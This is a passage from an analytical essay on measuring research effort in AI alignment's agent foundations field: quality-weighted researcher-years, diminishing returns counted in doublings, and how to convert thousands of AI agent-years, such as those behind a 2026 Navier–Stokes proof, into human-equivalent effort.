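Here $h_i$ is the number of researcher-years that person $i$ worked, and $q_i$ is how much they get done in a year compared with a typical researcher. If nine members of a ten-person field are typical and the tenth gets ten times as much done, the adjusted effort $Q$ is 19 for each year they all work. Losing the tenth person would reduce the headcount by 10% and $Q$ by more than half.

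Differences this large are common in science, at least in the number of papers people write. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka reported that the number of chemists and physicists who had written $n$ papers was roughly proportional to $1/n^2$. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, this implies that about 6% of authors, or two people in a field of 30, write 45% of the papers.

Some of this skew comes from people who publish once and leave, and researcher-years already allow for that. But the physicist William Shockley compared people at the same laboratories over the same few years and still found very large differences in output. He suggested in 1957 that writing a paper depends on several abilities that multiply together, such as choosing a good problem, persisting with it and writing up the result. With eight such abilities, someone who is 50% better at each would produce 1.5⁸, or about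 26, times as much.

Papers are a crude measure of quality, particularly in a field that publishes many of its ideas as forum posts. A bigger problem is that people usually learn who was productive by looking at the results. If researchers get low weights because they didn't solve the problem, the adjusted total for a failed field will always be small, and the field will always seem to have received too little effort. Weights would have to come from evidence available beforehand, such as a person's earlier work. Pay would be unsuitable, since in 2021 MIRI paid one programmer four times as much as one of its theorists.

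Soares's 1,000-year example shows how much the weights could matter. He thought the 900 parallel years would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with 10% of them doing the job correctly half the time. An ordinary count would give 18,000 researcher-years, 20 times the 900 useful ones.

### Counting in doublings

Another proposal, from a discussion about the value of careers in AI safety, is to think in doublings of a field's cumulative quality-adjusted effort. The person who proposed it pointed out that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. It may therefore be more realistic to assume that each doubling reduces the risk from AI by a similar percentage, at least over some range. Adding $\Delta$ researcher-years to a field that already has $Q$ gives

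$$\log_2\frac{Q+\Delta}{Q}$$

doublings. The same number of years therefore matters more to a small field. Resolution's five-person agent foundations team will do 20 researcher-years in four years if everyone works full-time. That would be 0.23 of a doubling for agent foundations under the middle scope, but only 0.02 to 0.08 for interpretability, using the range of 330 to 1,700 researcher-years.

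Another practical advantage of doublings is that errors affecting everyone equally cancel out. If researchers really spent only 80% of their time on research, both $Q$ and $\Delta$ shrink by a fifth and the answer stays the same. The choice of scope doesn't cancel out, and going from the narrow total to the middle one is about one and a half doublings, almost as much as the smallest likely gap between agent foundations and interpretability.

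The assumption of steadily diminishing returns is also open to doubt. One commenter thought the shape of the curve was extraordinarily hard to know, and gave the example of a brilliant researcher who could never solve AI safety alone but might do it with a whole organisation. The formula would treat a hundred times as much talent as just under seven doublings, each bringing a small improvement. That wouldn't describe what the organisation adds if the researcher alone had almost no chance. Returns in agent foundations could well still be increasing, in which case small additions of effort would achieve less than the formula suggests and a large one would achieve more.

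### What is an agent-year worth?

In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 AI agents working at the same time, and a solution 88 hours after the first agents started. At 2,000 hours to a working year, that is

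$$\frac{10{,}000\times 88}{2{,}000}=440$$

agent-years, almost four times the middle total for agent foundations. The true number is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. If all 10,000 were there only for the last 38 hours, it would be 190.

It isn't obvious how to convert agent-years into human ones, and the method makes an enormous difference:

- Counting each agent as a person gives 190 to 440 researcher-years.
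- OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* At the 2016 rate of $250,000 to $375,000 per researcher-year, that would pay for 40 to 60.
- The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person who wrote down 1,000 words of reasoning an hour would need roughly 50,000 years to produce as many.

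The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, which is far worse than any of the uncertainty about MIRI's staff.

It might be better to estimate how long people would have taken to get the same result. *Some claims I've been repeating in conversation a bunch* measures AI help with alignment this way, by describing a hypothetical year in which the field produces as much as it would have in more than 100 years without AI. But this requires knowing how long the unassisted work would have taken. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the Navier–Stokes question for about 90 years, and nobody knows how many more they would have needed.

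Measuring output directly is no easier. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that submissions of new papers have doubled in less than a year in some areas of mathematics, and that AI is clearly adding to the amount of work. METR found it hard to put a value on those contributions. As a crude measure, it counted problems from well-known lists that had been solved with AI, and as of August it had counted three for 2026.

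The value also depends on what the work is for. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026), mathematicians said that the Navier–Stokes solution wasn't teaching them much. A correct proof that nobody learns from would be worth less in agent foundations than in most of mathematics, because agent foundations researchers mainly want to understand agents.

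The Navier–Stokes result is also some evidence that theory can be hurried. OpenAI had separate groups of agents try different approaches, then used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights and pass them between groups. So the agents did stack to some extent, which Soares couldn't get human leaders to do. But they started with 90 years of mathematics and a precisely stated problem, which agent foundations mostly lacks.

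### AI in agent foundations so far

AI has probably had little effect on the agent foundations total up to the end of 2025. In a discussion from around then, *What kind of alignment research do you hope to speed up anyway?*, one participant thought AI could be useful for tiling agents if it invented fake proofs less often. Proof-checking software now largely deals with that problem for claims researchers can state formally, but it can't check whether they've chosen the right definition of trust or agency.

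In March 2026 someone asked *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. A reply, apparently from Wentworth, said that David Lorell tried to hand something to a language model at least once a day. The models were good at finding known facts, often wrote useful code, and occasionally completed a dense proof that needed no new concepts, but they were "almost always useless" for anything novel. A later reply said that two newer models, Fable and Sol, were definite upgrades at what earlier models already did fairly well, though its writer was undecided about new theory. Even that assessment is probably out of date, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system was much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, which came after Sol.

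There are a few signs of heavier AI use since then. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which came out of the MATS training programme in October, models a person's present and future selves as players in a game. Its mathematics was produced with "substantial AI assistance". The topic is close to decision theory and belongs in the broad scope at most. The researcher's hours don't measure how much work the AI did. Gillen gives AI assistance as one reason the new agent foundations team joined Resolution, but doesn't know how much it will help.

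For 2026, a modest speed-up would barely change the total. If 15 full-time researchers work 10% faster, they gain the equivalent of 1.5 researcher-years, and even doubling their speed would add only 15. But by some of the conversions above, thousands of agents working on the field's problems for a few days could exceed everything people have done so far. The sensible approach is to keep AI work out of the sum and report it separately in agent-hours or dollars, much as the OECD recommends for unpaid contributors.

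Leaving out research done by AI agents will probably distort the totals for the comparison fields sooner than the total for agent foundations. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose ideas and run experiments on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers. On this problem, agents can try something, measure how well it worked and try again. Much of RLHF-style alignment and interpretability is similar, but a theorist looking for a definition usually has nothing to measure.

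Headcounts may soon be misleading for agent foundations as well. Resolution expects that it will need to grow further "in compute and/or humans". If it mostly buys computing power, it could do several times as much research with the same staff.
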